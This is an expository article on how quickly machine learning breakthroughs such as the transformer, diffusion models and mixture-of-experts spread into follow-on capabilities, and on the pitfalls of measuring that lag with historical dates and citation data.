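# How quickly machine learning breakthroughs spread into follow-on capability gains

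## What the lag is and how it can be measured

In machine learning, programs acquire their abilities from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Much of the field's recent progress comes from a fairly small number of new methods and findings. One is the transformer, the network design used in nearly all current language models. Another is the finding that a language model solves harder problems after training that rewards it for reasoning at length. An *insight* is a method or finding on which later gains depend. A *capability wave* is the run of improvements across many models and tasks that follows an insight. *Diffusion* is the spread of an insight, or of a capability built on it, from its first holder to others.

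The lag between a machine learning breakthrough and the capability gains that follow it depends on which start and end dates are used, and researchers choose both differently. The first well-known language models built on the transformer appeared about one year after the paper that introduced it, while a transformer-based chatbot reached the general public after more than five.

### The stages an insight passes through

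A machine learning insight spreads in six stages: someone has the idea, someone shows convincingly that it works, other people reproduce it, other groups put it into their own models, someone scales it up, and the result becomes widely available. These stages overlap, and an insight can stall at any of them. The transformer went through all six, and its progress is well documented.

Until 2017 the standard networks for language were recurrent, which means they read a sentence one word at a time and carried forward a running summary. Each step had to wait for the one before it, which made poor use of chips that can do many calculations at once. Jakob Uszkoreit, a researcher at Google, proposed dropping recurrence and relying on attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh every word in a sentence against every other in a single step. In June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*, by Vaswani,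 Shazeer and colleagues, described the finished design.

The same paper included the demonstration, on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Benchmark results are persuasive because outsiders can check them, but a score covers only what is on the test, and it no longer distinguishes the best systems once they approach full marks. The usual score in translation is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with human translations. The larger transformer scored 28.4 from English to German, about two points above the best earlier result, which came from several models working together.

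The larger transformer also took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, under a third of what the best rival had used. Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It gives a rough idea of what the model cost, and outsiders can use it to judge what copying the result would take, although a badly run project can use a lot of computation and get little for it.

Replication means deliberately rebuilding a published or announced result from scratch. In *Microsoft's Submission to the WMT2018 News Translation Task* (2018), the company's researchers first rebuilt the University of Edinburgh's strong recurrent system from the previous year, reproducing most of its steps, and then swapped in transformers. A single model's score on the 2017 German test rose from 27.7 to 30.0, so transformers still produced a gain when a different team used them in a system based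 on another group's design.

The field also adopted the transformer quickly. *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2018) summarised the entries to the field's annual contest, whose results appeared 16 months after the transformer paper. Twenty-nine systems used the transformer, four kept the older attention design, three relied on phrase statistics and two on hand-written rules. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (Popescu-Belis, 2019) slightly overstated this count by saying that "virtually all" systems in the contest used the transformer, and added that most translation toolkits already included it.

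*Innovation adoption* (Zhai, Ding and Zhang, 2021) names three hurdles that delay a new method: few people have access to it, nobody knows yet whether it is any good, and somebody has to keep promoting it. All three are lower in machine learning, which helps explain why methods spread so fast. Researchers post papers for free, often with code, and shared benchmarks settle much of the argument about quality. One translation model also needed only eight chips and three and a half days to train, so there was little else to delay its adoption.

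Scaling up raised a different barrier, because a follower now needed money and hardware as well as the paper. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, with an estimated 3.1 × 10²³ operations, roughly 14,000 times as many as the larger transformer of 2017 required.

Wide availability takes two main forms. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight* model (the numbers set during training) and run or modify it without asking permission. A *closed* model is available only through its maker's service, so the maker can refuse customers, monitor use or withdraw the model. The *frontier* is the highest capability level reached by any model released by a given date. The models at the frontier have usually been closed. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. This gap is an example of a *follower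 lag*, the time between the first model to reach a given capability level and the first model from a second group to reach it.

### One insight, several lags

The lag can be measured from June 2017 to four end points. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, and Google's BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, followed that October. GPT-3 came out in May 2020. ChatGPT, a free chat page running a descendant of GPT-3, opened in November 2022.

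The remaining end point, when the transformer became the most common architecture in language research, is harder to date. In *Citations Are Late*, Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026) found recurrent models ahead in 2016 and transformers far ahead by 2022. Narrower evidence suggests the change came near 2020. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) reports that 12 of 13 earlier studies of what networks learn about grammar examined LSTMs, a type of recurrent model, while all nine from 2020 examined transformers. A fair estimate of the lag is about three years, with an uncertainty of a year or more in either direction.

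| End point | Date | Lag from the transformer paper (June 2017) | Lag from the attention paper (September 2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GPT model | June 2018 | 1 year | 3 years 9 months |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 2 years 11 months | 5 years 8 months |
| Most common architecture in language research | about 2020 | about 3 years | 5 to 6 years |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 5 years 5 months | 8 years 2 months |

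The last column shows how much the start date matters. Attention is older than the transformer. Popescu-Belis notes that the paper that introduced it to translation, as an addition to recurrent networks, first appeared online in September 2014. That is a reasonable start date for measuring how long a basic idea takes to produce useful results, but a measure of how much notice competitors had of the transformer should start in June 2017, since nobody could copy the design before then.

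The end dates are also hard to interpret, because a later product depends on more than one insight. Besides the transformer, ChatGPT depended on training with human preferences and on much more computation than the 2017 models used. Its five-year lag includes the time these took to develop, so it doesn't measure how long the transformer took to spread. The transformer had already spread through one field, machine translation, by the 2018 translation contest.

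Other insights have spread far more slowly than the transformer, which took 16 months to take over a contest. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997. *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network* (2026) dates its first appearance at the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference, a leading venue for language research, to 2013, 16 years later.

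### The S-shaped curve, and what it counts

Adoption rarely proceeds at an even pace. A few groups try a method, others see the results and copy them, and growth slows when few are left to convert. Plotted over time, the total number of adopters traces an S. The simplest formula for it is the logistic curve,

$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of adopters by time $t$, $K$ is the ceiling, $t_0$ is the moment at which half of that ceiling has adopted, and $r$ sets the speed. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about $4.4/r$. With $r = 1.5$ per year that is close to three years, and a study that dates adoption from the 10% mark will report a lag a year and a half shorter than a study that waits for 50%. The two would be describing the same curve.

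Forecasters can infer very little from the first data points about how large the wave will become, because growth well before the midpoint is almost purely exponential whatever the ceiling. Real waves also do not always stay at the ceiling. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) fitted logistic curves with a declining tail to 7.2 million computer science papers, counting each noun that had become established in abstracts as an idea. The stock of active ideas rose after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the current era of deep learning, and again after the transformer. Each time it later fell below its ceiling, more steeply after the transformer. But nouns in abstracts only track what researchers are writing about. Researchers can move on from a topic while the models built on it keep improving, so a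 falling curve of this kind does not mean that the capability wave has ended.

An idea spreads when people read about it, a method when people build with it, and a finished capability when people can use it. These can happen years apart. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, collected 108,514 papers that cite the publications behind 62 language models and used another model to sort the citations into background mentions and real use. Only 22,504 of the papers, about one in five, were classified as using the model they cited. The sorting caught 58% of the sentences that described real use and wrongly flagged 6% of the others, so this share is rough, but citation counts clearly overstate the number of users.

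Finished capabilities can also spread faster than the ideas behind them. People can use an open-weight model without having read the paper, and the public can use a closed model while its maker keeps the method secret. Conversely, a method can be widely known long before anyone can afford to do much with it. Research interest in language models built on the transformer was still growing well after the architecture had become standard. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024) reports that 35% of papers at the ACL conference in 2020 mentioned at least one language model, compared with 84% at EMNLP, another leading language conference, in 2023.

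### Truncation

Any claim that diffusion is speeding up must account for truncation, the bias that arises because recent data omit slow cases that have not finished yet. Suppose that half of each year's insights take one year to produce a wave and half take five. The true average lag is three years, and someone who looks back at the end of 2026 will find that average for the insights of 2015. But only the fast half of the 2024 insights will have produced a wave by then, so their measured average lag will be one year. Diffusion will appear to have become three times as fast, although the true average has not changed.

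In Trišović's results, research use of language models from 2019 peaked about 4.0 years after release, while use of models from 2023 peaked after about 1.5 years. However, the data stopped at the end of 2025, so no model from 2023 could have shown a peak at four years. The estimates for individual models also exclude those whose use was still rising, which probably include slow cases. The trend toward earlier peaks still held when Trišović counted only models above a minimum age, so truncation is unlikely to explain all of it.

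Citation counts have the same weakness because recent papers have had less time to collect citations, as Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022) point out in *D3* for computer science as a whole. The usual remedy is to compare old and new insights over equal periods, for instance by measuring the fraction of each year's insights that spread within two years. Another is to include insights that have not yet spread and record their lag as at least the time elapsed so far. Both remedies need data on insights that have not spread, which few people collect.

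### Why the lag matters, and where the evidence comes from

For safety work and governance, the lag limits how long others have to prepare. Testing a dangerous capability, building a safeguard against it and passing a law all take months or years. While only one company has the capability, a regulator has only that company to deal with, and the company can still restrict access. After an open-weight release, nobody can recall the copies. Diffusion also has benefits, because outside researchers can study a model's faults only when they have access to it. The choice of dates matters because a planner who treated the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT as typical notice would badly misjudge how soon rival laboratories could use the method. The *warning time*, from the first usable sign of a capability to the date by which a safeguard must work, can be much shorter than the lag measured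 in hindsight.

Researchers have used several kinds of evidence, which capture different stages of the lag. Histories of famous advances trace a success back to its origin, so they tend to give long lags and omit ideas that never succeeded. Citation records cover thousands of papers but track ideas better than capabilities, and some citation measures require a long wait. The disruption index that Ustyuzhanin and colleagues examined, for example, needs five years of later citations, so it could not score a 2017 paper until 2022. Code and model releases date the point at which others can use a method. Case studies of replication record how long particular groups needed and what delayed them. Benchmark scores measure follower lags directly and can also show whether progress across many models sped up after an insight. In training experiments, researchers run old and new methods at several scales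 to separate the contribution of the insight from that of extra computation. Most of this evidence measures the lag from publication or release. If a laboratory had the method earlier and did not disclose it, the lag from discovery was longer than the public record suggests.

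## Dating famous advances back to their origins

The simplest way to measure the lag is to start from a famous advance and count back to the ideas behind it. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and entrepreneur, did this for six advances in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 essay on the website Edge. He measured two lags for each, one from the year someone proposed its main algorithm and one from the year its main dataset became available.

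| Advance | Main algorithm | Lag (years) | Main dataset | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition (1994) | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess (1997) | NegaScout, a search method | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation (2005) | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
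| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* (2011) | Mixture-of-experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents, many from Wikipedia | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet classifies objects almost as well as people (2014) | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labelled images | 4 |
| Google DeepMind matches people at 29 Atari games (2015) | Q-learning | 23 | A collection of over 50 Atari games | 2 |

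The algorithm lags total 109 years and average 18.2, while the dataset lags total 16 years and average 2.7. Wissner-Gross described the dataset lag as about six times shorter (nearly seven without rounding) and suggested that data had held AI back more than algorithms had. On this view, good published algorithms often go unexploited until someone assembles a large, high-quality dataset, and prioritising datasets might bring a field's breakthroughs ten times sooner. Wissner-Gross added that the algorithms and hardware for passing standardised exams, or even the Turing test, might already exist.

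That guess was about half right. Language models now pass such exams, and they needed enormous amounts of text to do so. But they are transformers, and Google published the transformer a year after the essay appeared, so at least one important algorithm was still missing in 2016.

### What six successes leave out

Wissner-Gross picked from the most publicised advances of thirty years, so every algorithm in the comparison eventually worked. The average lag leaves out algorithms that led nowhere and large datasets that nobody put to good use. Six successes therefore cannot show how long an algorithm typically takes to lead to an advance, or how often new data makes an old algorithm succeed.

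Dataset lags would probably also be short even if data were never the obstacle, because teams generally use the newest suitable data available, and some collect it for the project itself. Google gathered its translation text in the same year as the result, so the lag is zero regardless of what had been holding translation back.

The comparison has no separate column for hardware, which is an important omission in the case of Deep Blue. The machine ran on 480 custom chess chips, according to its designer, Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*. One of Hsu's original goals for an earlier machine was to see what would happen if a chess computer ran a thousand times faster. IBM spent three years designing the chip for the first match against Kasparov in 1996, then made a major revision for the rematch. The grandmaster games that helped with the openings were six years old by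 then, so if the newest ingredient determines when an advance happens, hardware determined the timing of this one.

Wissner-Gross also dated algorithms and datasets differently. He measured the lag from the original algorithm, even though five of the six systems used what the essay calls a "variant" of it. He dated Watson's documents from their last update, although Wikipedia, one of their sources, had opened in 2001. DeepMind first described the Atari variant, which combined Q-learning with deep networks, in December 2013. If the lag is measured from that date, it falls from 23 years to little more than one.

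Some of the end dates are also disputable. Few specialists would now date human-level recognition of spontaneous speech to 1994, since Microsoft's researchers first announced parity with people on recorded telephone conversations in 2016.

### Two rules for choosing the start

One can date an advance from its *earliest ancestor*, the first publication of the idea it descends from, or from its *last missing piece*, the most recent component it needed. For GoogLeNet, the first rule gives Wissner-Gross's 25 years, or 34 counting from Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980, a forerunner of the convolutional network. The second rule gives two years, counting from AlexNet, which showed in 2012 how to train a large convolutional network on graphics chips. GoogLeNet's designers credited the field's recent progress mainly to new ideas and better network designs, and less to bigger datasets or faster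 hardware.

**Diffusion models** generate images by removing noise. During training, a fixed procedure repeatedly adds a little random noise to a picture until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse each step. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new picture. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues introduced the method in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015) and tried it on handwritten digits, small photographs and textures such as tree bark. They also released their code, so other researchers did not have to wait for software.

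Five years later, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) showed in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that diffusion models could generate high-quality images. They knew of no earlier demonstration. Their network learned to predict the noise in a picture, and they simplified the training objective so that nearly clean pictures, where the task is easy, counted for less. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the simpler objective lowered the model's FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 13.51 to 3.17. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had also used CIFAR-10, so the improvement came from better methods and a stronger network rather than new data. That network borrowed parts from the transformer, which did not exist in 2015.

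Data mattered more in the next step. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) describes OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which generated detailed pictures from written descriptions by combining diffusion with CLIP, a 2021 model that had learned to match images with captions. In *Image Generation Models*, a history of the field, Shirvani (2026) credits progress to algorithms, computing power and large-scale data together, including image-text pairs from the internet. The 2022 generators came seven years after the original paper and just under two years after the 2020 revival. The lag is less than a year if counted from classifier-free guidance, a 2021 technique that makes a picture follow its description more closely.

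The earliest precursor is just as hard to identify. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues credit work on physics and probability from 1908, 1949, 1997 and 2001. Counting from 1908 would give a lag of 114 years.

**Mixture-of-experts.** A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a gating network that sets how much each expert contributes to the output for a given input. The survey *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026) traces the design to 1991. Researchers kept working on it. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) cites a hierarchical version from 1994 and mathematical results from 1995 and 1999, and *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites later attempts to use the idea in deep networks.

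*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the version that mattered for language models. Its layers held up to thousands of experts but used only a handful for each example, so a model could gain parameters without a matching rise in computation. Google's Switch Transformer brought such layers into very large transformers in 2021, and by early 2024 they were in general use, with Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE among the best-known open-weight examples. That was 33 years after the original design, seven after the 2017 paper and three after the Switch Transformer. The savings matter most in very large models, and these hardly existed before 2020, which probably explains part of the delay.

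Wissner-Gross also traces Watson to the 1991 design, a lag of 20 years. An old idea has a different lag for each successful system that builds on it, and later systems have longer lags.

**Step-by-step prompting.** In January 2022 Google researchers reported that language models solve more problems when the prompt includes examples with the working written out. On a set of school mathematics problems, the technique raised the score of PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, from 18% to 57% without any retraining. OpenAI released the first *reasoning model* in September 2024, two years and eight months after the prompting result. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, which it learns to do largely by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

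Wissner-Gross dated the Atari result from Q-learning, an early reinforcement learning algorithm. Dated the same way, the reasoning model would go back to about 1992, when Ronald Williams published a widely used method for training neural networks with rewards. That gives a lag of 32 years. The last missing piece is harder to identify because OpenAI did not publish its training method. Step-by-step prompting is the last major piece that outsiders can date with confidence, and any later piece would shorten the lag.

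| Advance | Earliest ancestor | Lag | Last missing piece | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | Convolutional network (1989) | 25 years | AlexNet (2012) | 2 years |
| Text-to-image generators (2022) | First diffusion paper (2015) | 7 years | Diffusion revival (2020) | 2 years |
| Mixture-of-experts in general use in large models (2024) | Original design (1991) | 33 years | Few experts per example (2017) | 7 years |
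| First reasoning model (2024) | Training networks with rewards (1992) | 32 years | Step-by-step prompting (2022) | under 3 years |

The average lag is about 24 years under the first rule and about three and a half under the second, even though both columns contain only algorithms. Changing how algorithms are dated can therefore produce a sevenfold gap like the one Wissner-Gross found between algorithms and datasets, which greatly weakens the case that data set the pace. Data may still have been the bottleneck in some of the six advances, plausibly including translation, but the averages are not evidence of this.

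For a planner, it is more useful to date an advance from when its last missing piece arrived, but people usually recognise that piece only afterwards. In 2019 nobody could have known that diffusion models needed only a new training objective and a better network to produce good images.

### Korzekwa's patterns

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for patterns in technology more widely. Its researcher Rick Korzekwa reports in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) that the first version of a technology usually has little practical use. For example, the first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a message the length of a couple of tweets, and it failed completely after three weeks.

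Improvement is often fast after a first demonstration. The maximum intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but every six months for more than 15 years after the laser was invented in 1960. Lesser-known advances also tend to come shortly before the famous one. For example, the argon flash, a very bright lamp driven by explosives, came before the laser, in the 1940s. If machine learning follows these patterns, a weak first demonstration may be the best warning available, and there may be little time to act on it.

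The evidence for the patterns is fairly weak. Korzekwa had not checked them rigorously and saw a roughly 50% chance that at least one was mostly wrong. The examples come largely from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Its researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain sudden jumps, which favours technologies with a clear first version. When a reader raised this objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa called it "basically right". Another commenter pointed out that the steam engine's history could start with Thomas Newcomen's engine or with steam-powered devices from antiquity, and that choice would change every later figure.

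None of Korzekwa's examples comes from AI, but the larger study included chess programs and AlexNet. AI Impacts found no jump in either case equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, though it based AlexNet's earlier rate on only two years of contest results.

The machine learning cases fit the patterns unevenly. Diffusion models were weak when introduced in 2015 and improved quickly only after the 2020 version. The transformer and step-by-step prompting were useful from the start, so a safety team waiting for a clumsy prototype as a warning would not have seen one in either case.

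### What the dates can show about a trend

In Wissner-Gross's comparison, the lag between an algorithm and the advance that used it mostly grows over time, from 10 years for the 1994 advance to 23 for the 2015 one. This doesn't show that breakthroughs were spreading more slowly. The six algorithms all date from 1983 to 1992, while the advances run from 1994 to 2015, so later advances were bound to have longer lags. Recent insights are subject to the opposite error, because their slower follow-on advances haven't happened yet, which makes them seem to spread faster than they do.

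The lags measured from the last missing piece also show no clear trend, and a single judgement can noticeably change their average. For example, dating mixture-of-experts from the Switch Transformer instead of the 2017 paper would cut the average for the four advances from about three and a half years to about two and a half.

Tracing famous advances back to their origins is better at showing what lags are possible than what lag is typical. An idea can be public for decades before it matters, and the last step can take less than three years once the necessary components exist. Tracing origins can also correct a mistaken account of what was missing, as the reuse of CIFAR-10 does for diffusion models. To find out whether the typical lag is shrinking, researchers need data that include the failures. Citation records come closer to meeting that need because they also cover papers that hardly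 anyone took up.

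## Citation records: how fast papers are taken up

Citation databases include papers that nobody built on, but researchers who measure speed tend to drop them, because they measure the time a paper takes to reach a given number of citations and these papers never reach it. Several studies have found that uptake in machine learning is getting faster, and most of them have this problem.

### The time to 25 citations

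Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, collected 106,622 full-length papers published by 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. They sorted the papers into five subfields and five-year groups, then counted how many days each paper with at least 25 citations took to reach 25. The average fell from about 1,150 days to about 700. They chose 25 because it is close to the median citation count, so the average excludes roughly half of the papers.

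Li and colleagues also measured how long the most-cited fifth of papers took to reach 100 citations. Between 2010 and 2019 this fell from 1,100 days to 800 on average, and to 400 in computer vision. They suspect the time fell further in vision because results there are quick to reproduce on standard test datasets, and they credit the wider speed-up to preprints and shared code. They did not test either explanation.

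Some of the fall probably comes from the choice of start date. Li and colleagues appear to count from formal publication at the conference, although many papers have been online for months by then. One of the fastest papers they measured, on a vision network called CSWin Transformer, reached 25 citations in one day. Nobody reads a paper and publishes a response within a day, so these citations must have come from people who had read the preprint. Preprints became standard in the 2010s, so the measured time would have dropped in those years even if readers had responded no faster.

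The database, OpenAlex, also contains errors. Two of its five fastest machine learning papers are AlexNet, at 20 days, and the original paper on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by competing against a second network that tries to spot fakes, at 17. OpenAlex dates both to 2017, but they appeared in 2012 and 2014 and were already famous by 2017. Other errors make uptake look slower than it was. OpenAlex often keeps separate records for the preprint and the conference version of a paper, which splits the citations between them. Li and colleagues give the transformer paper 206,819 citations on Google Scholar but only 6,466 on OpenAlex, or 21,210 elsewhere in the same study. They argue, plausibly, that such errors matter little for comparisons between subfields, but the errors are more likely to distort comparisons over time because preprints have become more common.

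### A fall with no real change

Truncation can produce a fall of this size by itself. Suppose that every paper eventually collects 25 citations, and that the time needed is spread evenly between 200 and 2,000 days. Papers from 2000 will show the true average of 1,100 days. But if a group of papers has been out for exactly three years, or 1,095 days, only those that needed 1,095 days or less have reached 25 citations. These make up about half the group, and their average is

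$$\frac{200 + 1{,}095}{2} \approx 648 \text{ days.}$$

The measured time has fallen by 41%, although nothing about uptake has changed. The fall that Li and colleagues report is 39%.

A five-year group mixes papers of different ages, which slightly changes the calculation. If papers came out at an even pace from 2020 to 2024 and someone counted their citations at the end of 2024, about 40% would have reached 25 citations, taking about 740 days on average. Li and colleagues' figure for the most recent papers is close to this, at 700 days, so it is very weak evidence of a real speed-up.

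Li and colleagues did little to guard against this. They point out that papers published after 2020 have had less time to collect citations, but only to explain why total citation counts fall in those years. They also write that they counted citations within a fixed window after publication, but they don't give its length, and their definition of the measure doesn't mention a window. A five-year window would have given papers in all the groups up to 2019 equal time to collect citations. It would not have helped with the 2020–2024 group, since most of those papers hadn't been out for five years.

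However, the steepest fall came between 2010 and 2019. Under the same assumptions, papers from 2015–2019 would average about 1,096 days if checked at the end of 2024, almost exactly the true figure, because nearly all of them would have had enough time.

The reply is weaker if some papers are very slow. Suppose nine papers in ten take 900 days on average and the tenth takes 4,000, or eleven years, for a true average of 1,210 days. No paper from 2015–2019 had been out for 4,000 days by the end of 2024, so the slow papers would be missing and that group would average 900. That 26% fall is about the same as the fall from 1,100 to 800 days among the most-cited papers. Slow papers are less likely to explain the drop in computer vision. For a typical time of 400 days to become an average of 1,100, about a fifth of the most-cited vision papers would have to take eleven years to reach 100 citations,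 which seems unlikely for papers that are popular by definition. So the speed-up in vision is probably at least partly real, apart from whatever the dating of preprints contributed.

*The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study, shows how strong the effect can be. It measured the wait from posting to first citation for 116,813 AI preprints from 1993 to 2019. Measuring from the posting date avoids the problem with conference dates. The average wait was about 1.5 years for preprints from 2000–2007 and about one year for those from 2008–2013. For 2019 it was 0.22 year for preprints that also appeared in a journal or at a conference, and 0.12 year for the rest.

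But Tang and colleagues downloaded the preprint records on 6 February 2020. If they collected the citations at about the same time, the 2019 preprints had had between a few weeks and 13 months to attract one, so none could have shown a wait of 1.5 years. If preprints had come out evenly through 2019 and first citations had arrived at a steady rate, the measured wait would have averaged no more than about 0.37 year, however slow that rate was. This cutoff could therefore account for most of the drop from 1.5 years. The rest, from 0.37 year to between 0.12 and 0.22, may be a real acceleration, although a rush of submissions late in the year would also have shortened the measured wait.

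### Citation inflation

The number of papers that could cite a given result has also grown enormously. This growth is a form of *citation inflation*, in which a given number of citations becomes easier to reach because researchers make more of them.

Suppose one in every thousand new papers cites a certain result. The result will reach 25 citations after 25,000 new papers have come out, which takes about 1,140 days at 8,000 papers a year and about 700 days at 13,000. In this example, a rise of just over 60% in the number of papers published each year would reproduce the whole fall that Li and colleagues found, even if no researcher took up new work any faster.

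The example overstates the effect, because a growing field also produces more papers that compete for citations. If the field grows at a constant rate and reference lists stay the same length, the two effects cancel out for the average paper. The average paper reaches 25 citations sooner only if growth accelerates, reference lists get longer, or people outside the field begin to cite its papers.

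Li and colleagues found that the output of the leading conferences grew much faster after 2015. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched titles and abstracts across all of science for 255 machine learning techniques and found 4.9 million papers from 1990 to 2025. The number per year rose steadily until about 2015 and then much faster. Only 28% of the papers were in computer science, while 23% were in engineering and 15% in medicine, which means that much of the potential audience for a new method is now outside the field that produced it. Tang and colleagues counted 46,097 new authors of AI preprints in 2019 alone.

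The years before 2020 are relatively safe from truncation, but they include the acceleration after 2015, so citation inflation could badly distort their figures. One remedy would be to measure how long a paper takes to be cited by a fixed share of new papers rather than a fixed number. Neither Li and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues did this.

It takes less time than it used to for 25 groups to build on a published method. A regulator who is interested only in that time doesn't need to know whether groups have become faster or just more numerous. The distinction matters for estimating how fast a competent rival can respond, because an increase in citing papers doesn't show that any one group has become faster.

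### Seven well-known algorithms

Zhai and colleagues tracked citations to seven algorithms up to the end of 2018. Five were older methods for analysing text and other data. The best known of these is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA, 2003), which sorts documents into topics by which words occur together. The other two, Word2Vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings have similar lists. By 2018, citations to the four oldest algorithms were falling after a long period of growth, citations to LDA were close to their peak, and citations to Word2Vec and GloVe were rising steeply. Zhai and colleagues concluded that the take-off phase had become shorter and faster.

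Zhai and colleagues based this on the shape of the yearly curves and did not define when a take-off begins or ends, so they give no figure for it. The usual truncation problem matters less here, because a take-off comes at the start of the record. The selection of algorithms is a bigger problem. They wanted algorithms that already had enough citations to show a typical course of diffusion. An algorithm from 1990 had 28 years to meet that condition and could have started slowly, but one from 2014 had only four years, so the method would have excluded it unless it took off quickly. The yearly counts are also not adjusted for growth in the number of citing papers.

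Zhai and colleagues used co-authorship to infer how researchers had learned of each algorithm. They assumed that an author had found it independently, for example by reading the paper, if none of the author's collaborators had cited it earlier. Otherwise they assumed the author had learned of it from the collaborator who had cited it earliest. At first most adopters found the algorithm independently, but learning of it from collaborators later became as common or more common. Fewer than one adopter in ten passed the algorithm on, but those who did passed it to about five others.

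People who learned of an algorithm from a collaborator also appeared to adopt it faster, partly because of how Zhai and colleagues measured the delay. For established researchers who found the algorithm independently, they counted from the publication of the algorithm or of the paper that led to it. For those with a collaborator who already used it, they counted from the collaborator's first citation, which usually came later. The second group's measured delay would therefore tend to be shorter even if both groups had adopted the algorithm on the same day. Working with an experienced user quite likely speeds up adoption, but this comparison can't show by how much.

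### Mention and use

All of these studies treat a citation as a sign of uptake. Zhai and colleagues also counted people as adopters of an algorithm if they had only cited a paper that cited it. But researchers also cite papers to describe the history of a problem, compare their results with earlier ones or acknowledge an idea they chose not to use. A famous paper can collect such citations for years after people have stopped using its method.

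Trišović found that only about a fifth of the papers citing any of 62 language models really used one. Trišović counted a paper as using a model if the model helped produce the paper's results, for example by classifying documents or serving as the starting point for further training. Using a model to polish the text didn't count.

Trišović then worked out two figures for each model. The *time to peak* is the model's age when the yearly number of papers using it is highest. The *lifespan* is the length of time for which yearly use stays at or above half of that peak. Because both are relative to the model's own peak, a model popular in a small discipline can be compared with one used everywhere. To smooth out noise, Trišović fitted a parabola to each model's yearly counts and read both figures from the curve. A regression on the logarithm of time to peak gave a coefficient of −0.318 per release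 year, which means that each later year of release brought a time to peak shorter by

$$1 - e^{-0.318} \approx 27\%.$$

The lifespan shortened by about 23% a year. This is nearly the same finding as the one for time to peak, because a parabola falls exactly as fast as it rises. If a model's use starts near zero, the curve sets its lifespan at about 1.4 times its time to peak, regardless of how its use actually changed after the peak.

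Trišović took truncation more seriously than the other studies did. The analysis left out the three models whose use was still rising, then repeated the regression on progressively older sets of models. With all 57 models that had a clear peak, the time to peak fell by 27.2% a year. Without the models from 2023 it fell by 23.5%, and with only those from 2019 to 2021 it fell by 17.9%. Trišović reasonably argues that a pure artefact would have shrunk towards zero, but the estimate still shrank by a third. Either truncation inflated the headline figure or the speed-up was concentrated in the newest models, and this test doesn't show which. The evidence is also thinnest for the newest models. Those from 2023 have only three yearly counts each, and a parabola can fit any three points perfectly, so the fit doesn't show whether the curve is a good description.

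Adding the average time to peak to the release year reveals a pattern that the 27% figure hides.

| Release year | Models | Years of data | Time to peak | Approximate date of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | 7 | 4.0 years | start of 2023 |
| 2020 | 6 | 6 | 3.4 years | mid-2023 |
| 2021 | 6 | 5 | 2.9 years | late 2023 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 | 2.0 years | start of 2024 |
| 2023 | 19 | 3 | 1.5 years | mid-2024 |

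Use of every group peaked within the same year and a half, regardless of when the models came out. If all the models had peaked on the same day, the time to peak would have fallen by a full year with each release year. It fell by about 0.6 year, so one event that affected all the models could explain much of the shortening. The obvious candidate is the period after ChatGPT's release, when researchers could switch from many older models to much more capable ones. Another possibility is that the database was still missing many papers from 2025 when Trišović consulted it in February 2026, which would make use of every model appear to drop in the final year.

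If each generation of models has a shorter life than the last, a forecaster can extend the trend, and models from 2026 should peak within months. But if most of the compression came from a single changeover, the trend may already have stopped. Data on models from 2024 and 2025 would settle the question, but they will take a few more years to accumulate.

Citations can also peak earlier without faster uptake, if researchers start using a new model just as slowly as before but drop it sooner because a better one has come along. Faster replacement matters to scientists who need to repeat old experiments, and Trišović is mainly concerned with them. For the spread of capabilities, it matters more how soon the first users outside the original laboratory get a model working, and yearly counts are too coarse to show this.

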